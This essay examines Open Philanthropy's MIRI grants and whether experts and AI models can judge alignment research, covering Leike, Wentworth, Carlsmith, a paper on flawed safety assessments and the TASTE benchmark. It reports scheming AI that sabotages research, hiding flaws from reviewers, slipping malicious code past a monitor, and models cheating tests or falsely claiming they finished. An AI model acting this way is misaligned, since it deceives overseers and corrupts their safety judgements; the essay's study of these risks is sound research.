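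The number of people Open Philanthropy asked also matters. Suppose a result is unimportant but each expert still has a 10% chance of loving it. If ten experts read it, the chance that at least one is enthusiastic is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Open Philanthropy doesn't say how many others it approached about logical induction. It said it would not generally make a grant of this size to a research group because of one such review, and that it was also relying on its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI.

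### After the grants

The support continued for some years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose what to do. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer built on the theorem, publishing a related theory of rational choice for agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. So logical induction was useful to other theorists, which is more than the harshest reviewers of the earlier papers expected of those papers. But their work is also theory, and does not show that logical induction has made any AI system safer.

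MIRI itself became pessimistic. In December 2020 it said research it had started in 2017 had largely failed to meet its hopes. Most of that research was unpublished and separate from logical induction, so MIRI was not judging the theorem. In January 2024 MIRI announced it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought research on making AI safe was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now wanted governments to agree to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Later that year it parted with the team that had worked on the theory behind logical induction.

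The sceptical advisers deserve some credit, though the outcome does not prove them right. Ten years after the review, the most capable AI systems, including the one that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, come from deep learning, the case in which the advisers thought MIRI's research was least likely to help. The lack of a practical benefit is weaker evidence against the grants themselves, because Open Philanthropy knowingly paid for a small chance of a large benefit.

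MIRI and its sceptics also gave different reasons for expecting little from the research. Several advisers doubted that safe AI required a theory like this. MIRI still thought that people need to understand how an advanced AI reasons, but it changed course because it no longer expected them to reach that understanding in time. In the table of four steps, MIRI had become more pessimistic about the fourth step but still accepted the second. Nobody has yet built the smarter-than-human systems that would test the second step.

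## Research proposals in AI safety: how well experts and models can judge them

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked eight outside reviewers and four advisers to judge MIRI's best work, and they still disagreed about whether it mattered. AI companies now hope that AI systems will do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. People would have far more proposals and results to judge than any funder had in 2016. The plan makes sense only if judging this research is much easier than doing it, and researchers have argued for years about whether it is.

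### Is it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for the plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022). He wanted to build an automated researcher just good enough to make more progress on alignment than people can, so that people could evaluate its work instead of solving the whole problem themselves.

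Leike thinks that evaluation is easier than generation in most areas of life. He cites the widespread belief that P and NP are different. He also points out that football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and that shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he made the same claim about academic research, including alignment research.

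Leike's closest comparison is with NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that once sent some papers to two separate committees. Writing a NeurIPS paper typically takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews of three hours each take 12 hours in total. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike calls an incredibly high rate.

The 77% agreement is less impressive given how many papers the conference rejects. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, two committees choosing at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. Even with 77% agreement, each committee would, at that acceptance rate, reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. So the reviewers found some real signal in very little time, but they were unreliable about which papers deserved acceptance. Leike also grants that getting into NeurIPS may not mean that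 a paper advances science.

When Leike suggested the plan earlier in 2022, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objected that it ignored Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. If developers reward an AI system for proposals that reviewers like, it may learn to write proposals that fool them. Wentworth argued that only a small fraction of the ten-page documents that would persuade a reviewer should be correct, because correctness is an extra, complicated condition. If only one persuasive document in a million is correct, a system that searches only for persuasiveness will almost always find a wrong one.

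Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, replied that the same argument would apply to people, who sometimes produce good research even though most of the persuasive documents they could write are also wrong. He agreed that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work if the review is short, but he expected the reverse in a long review with well-informed critics looking for holes.

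Wentworth's best answer is that people don't judge each other's documents in isolation. An author can take others through how she reached her conclusion, and it is harder for a person to fake a whole train of thought than a conclusion. He doubts that this protection extends to an AI system, which may think very differently from us and for which inventing a human-looking argument could be easier than following one.

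He also attacked the general principle with an example from computing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. The author can keep to programs he understands, while the checker has to deal with whatever he is given. Christiano answered that the checker can reject any program he can't follow and ask for another. This works if the author can find a good program that is also easy to check. Nobody knows whether alignment has solutions like that, and a reviewer won't reject a flawed proposal he wrongly thinks he understands.

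Leike makes a strong argument that if people can't recognise good alignment research, human researchers have a problem too, because anyone who solved alignment couldn't convince the others. One reply in the 2022 discussion was that people make honest mistakes, whereas training may select for AI proposals that look right when they are wrong.

Much of the disagreement goes away if one separates the claim that judging is easier than inventing from the claim that people judge well. In cryptography, for example, mathematicians spent far more effort learning how ciphers fail than designing the widely used cipher AES, and they still can't prove that AES is secure. People have often trusted bad ciphers, but Christiano can still be right that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one.

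Leike's plan needs reviewers who rarely accept a flawed proposal. Rejecting many good ones is acceptable, because an AI system can always produce more. He thinks unaided reviewers are unlikely to be this reliable, but hopes that reviewers will be if AI systems help them find flaws. Even then, he warns about deliberate deception. A malicious system could hide a flaw in a training program by controlling only the program's random numbers, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it.

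### Three ways to evaluate research

Christiano also said that alignment lies somewhere between mathematics, where checking a result is much easier than finding one, and subjects that rest on complicated judgements. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), similarly sorts research by how people can evaluate it.

| Category | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment research |
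|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | See whether a measurement has improved | Making a model cheat less often on its tasks |
| Normal science | Run experiments, test predictions or check mathematics | Discovering that models trained to write insecure code also misbehave in other ways |
| Conceptual research | Think about it and argue | Logical induction |

Carlsmith counts mathematics as normal science because people have strong, well-established ways to check it. Yet he lists the logical induction paper, which consists largely of theorems, under conceptual research. This makes sense if the theorems are much easier to evaluate than their relevance to AI safety. His categories depend on how people evaluate an idea, not on how profound it is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions.

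People can now test some research proposals that they could once judge only by argument. In 2018 several researchers proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, so that each could expose the other's mistakes. People can now try this with real models.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research. Experimenters can inspect and change a model's internal workings and rerun a test at computer speed, which biologists can't do with a brain. He is much less confident about conceptual research, because philosophers and forecasters have a poor record of settling their disagreements. Leike wrote similarly in 2022 that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given conceptual work is real progress.

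Carlsmith proposes automating the experiments first and using them to improve how people judge everything else. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether an AI system helps people notice the ones they had missed. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help. He doesn't claim that such methods will always work, and he doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new string theory, however well someone divided the task.

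### How a safety assessment could be wrong without sabotage

Much of the worry about automated alignment research concerns scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues a goal of its own and might sabotage the work. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) set this possibility aside and argue that automated alignment research could fail even if every AI researcher involved is honest.

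1. Each generation of AI systems helps people study the next one. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy the new system, which then helps to assess its successor.
2. The assessment depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success. Researchers can't put a system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. Someone has to decide how much these say about the real system, and how to combine them.
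3. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. AI systems that learn from human approval will make mistakes too, particularly ones that people don't notice.
4. Reviewers will find these mistakes harder to catch than those in human research.
5. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Here the developers may deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.
6. So AI systems have to perform these tasks reliably the first time, and nobody yet knows how to train them to do so.

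Combining the evidence in step 2 is harder than it may seem. Suppose that a safe system passes every test, a scheming one has an even chance of passing each test, and the developers start out thinking that scheming is as likely as not. If a system passes ten independent tests, the chance that it is scheming falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1%. But if all ten tests rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, in which case a schemer would pass them all, the chance that the system is scheming is still about 9%. A thousand more tests based on the same theory would hardly change this figure. Developers who treated the ten tests as independent would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly a hundred, even if every test report were accurate.

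Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for step 4:

- training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers miss;
- AI systems make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers don't know to look for them;
- copies of one model share the same training and so tend to share mistakes;
- AI systems produce so much research that links between results are hard to spot;
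- an advanced system's argument may be too difficult for any person to follow.

They illustrate the second reason by imagining an AI researcher that saves a secret test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested can see it.

Step 4 is probably the weakest premise. The five reasons are plausible, but most of the evidence so far concerns mistakes that people caught. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are currently easy to catch. Reviewers also have some advantages with AI that they lack with human colleagues, such as being able to run the same system a hundred times or ask another model to criticise its work. Leike reported that criticisms from an early model helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone.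 If step 4 is false, an assessment could still be badly wrong for the other reasons, but automation wouldn't necessarily make it worse.

Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the paper, although it credits Leike for review and discussions. Carlsmith's essay, which came out a year earlier, answers part of it. He agrees that the final assessment is partly conceptual, since someone has to fit the different kinds of evidence together. But he is cautiously optimistic that building a first automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances, so people could do most of the conceptual thinking while AI systems run experiments. Bowkis and colleagues are less comfortable with this division. An AI system that looks for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, how to set up the test and how to describe what happened, and these small choices affect the evidence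 that people later use.

Leike, by then at Anthropic, was still hopeful in early 2026. According to a blogger's summary preserved on the wiki page *jan leike*, he argued that developers are doing a good job of aligning existing systems, and that if they are really confident in one that is slightly less than superintelligent, they could have it do thousands of researcher-years of work in a few months. The blogger agreed that this is the best hope, but pointed out that the plan assumes today's alignment is more than superficial, and that some system will be both simple enough to align fully and clever enough to do the research. Bowkis and colleagues would add that the developers' confidence itself comes from a safety assessment.

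### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

None of these authors had measured how well alignment researchers judge proposals. *TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, presents what they describe as the first benchmark of how well AI models judge them. To build it, they had to find out how much experts agree.

The team began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. The team discarded some of these questions and added others, which left 45. One was what research would help when a defence against malicious instructions scores well on every benchmark but fails against new attacks. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of selection, mostly by AI models, reduced these to three per question, or 135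 in all.

One research proposal would test how often a model can get malicious code past a monitoring system. It would compare the model's success rate when it has only the monitor's rules and when it has also observed side effects, such as delays. The experiment would show whether developers need to hide these side effects.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them scored each proposal. They also rated their confidence on each question as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for every five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for an hour per five questions, and revised their scores.

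To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Two people who have just talked might agree only because one persuaded the other, so it was sensible to compare across pairs. The table gives the results for proposals that answered the same question, where random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
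|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Experienced researchers who chose between two proposals on the same question agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion didn't help overall, though it seems to have helped when the researcher was strongly confident afterwards. The 68% figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so its margin of error is more than ten points either way.

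The recorded discussions help explain the low agreement. In 17% of disagreements one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Mathematical referees make these mistakes too, and a colleague can correct them. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and an hour's conversation can't settle those that depend on what future AI systems will do. Another 21% came from different views about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality.

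### How filtering produced the 77%

A benchmark needs reasonably dependable answers, so Baig and colleagues kept only the clearest judgements. For each pair of proposals, they took one researcher's preference as the correct answer only if that researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also compared proposals written for different questions, which gave them many more pairs.

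Only 19 judgements between proposals on the same question passed the filter, out of a possible 540 (four researchers judging three pairs for each of 45 questions). Another 147 pairs compared proposals on different questions, bringing the total to 166. One proposal appeared in 40 of these pairs, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances. This left 92 pairs, 74 of which compare proposals on different questions.

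Other researchers agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person supplying the answer, and checked which was higher. The estimate uses 85 pairs, leaving out seven that produced only ties. It would have been between 70% and 82% if the limit on appearances had removed different pairs. In a shorter account, Baig and colleagues also give a more conventional figure of 83%, which counts only researchers who scored both proposals but covers just 50 of the pairs.

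The figure rose to 77% because the filter kept only pairs in which a confident researcher saw a large difference, not because the researchers became better judges. A funder with one grant left usually has to choose between proposals of similar quality, and for those the 53% or 49% is a better guide. The filter would probably have removed the proposals that Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed about.

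The filter also made the benchmark depend on a few people. One researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92 pairs and another for 27, while four of the ten supplied none. A model that scored well would mainly be predicting two people's preferences, though others share those preferences more than half the time.

### Agreement and accuracy

Baig and colleagues call the 77% an estimate of expert accuracy, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher independently finds it 87% of the time. Two researchers would then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.87² + 0.13² = 77% of the time.

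Now suppose they all share a false belief about AI that reverses their judgement on four pairs in ten. On those pairs, each picks the wrong proposal 87% of the time, so they still agree 77% of the time. But they are right on only 0.6 × 0.87 + 0.4 × 0.13 = 57% of all pairs, little better than guessing. The benchmark can't distinguish these situations, and the second involves the kind of systematic human error that Bowkis and colleagues worry about.

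The best of the 19 models in the main results, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60% of the time. All the others scored close enough to 50% that they might have been guessing. With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. If all 19 models were guessing, the best score would still reach about 60% roughly half the time. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some further evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

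Fable 5 did much better on pairs from different questions, scoring 69%. Combined with its overall score, this implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right, when guessing would get about 9. The instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but models still gave this as their main reason 42% of the time on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on other pairs. When the team hid the question, models improved by 17 points on the same-question pairs. Some models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

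The task may have been unusually hard for models, because Opus 4.6 had already removed most of the proposals it considered weak. The remaining proposals may have differed in ways that models tend to miss.

A model can agree with experts without judging proposals well. When Baig and colleagues added examples of the researchers' preferences to the instructions, a model called Kimi K3 reached 66%. But the models' written explanations showed that they often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, so the team left the examples out of the main test. Training a model to score highly on such a benchmark might teach it the judges' tastes, which is close to what Wentworth predicted.

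### Checks that come too late

A mathematician who misjudges a proof usually finds out eventually, and the delay rarely does much harm. Vladimir Voevodsky believed a false theorem of his own for more than twenty years, and other mathematicians stopped using it. Referees gave up on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2002, but a computer could still certify a revised version in 2014. Formal proofs are even easier to judge, since a program can check every step before anyone relies on the result.

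The proposals in TASTE describe experiments, so researchers could partly check them later by running those experiments. If two research fellows spent four months on each of the benchmark's 50 proposals, the work would take about 33 person-years. They would learn which experiments gave clear results, and perhaps which experts had good judgement. They still wouldn't know which results will help to make a much more capable system safe, because nobody has built that system yet.

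The decisive evidence about whether an AI system is safe overall may come only after it is deployed. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems first, but they have to judge whether those lessons apply to the stronger one. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts and repaired the mistakes, but developers who misjudge a system that can do great harm may not be able to do the same.

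Bowkis and colleagues therefore want to test people and AI systems on difficult judgements where someone already knows the answer. Researchers could give a model the notes from a finished project that it has never seen, and see whether it reaches the right conclusion. They could ask non-specialists to evaluate work with an AI system's help, then compare their verdicts with a specialist's. Or one team could hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find. Unlike TASTE, tests with known results or planted errors would measure accuracy. But such tests can only use questions that people have already answered, and the hardest judgements about a new AI system may not resemble those.
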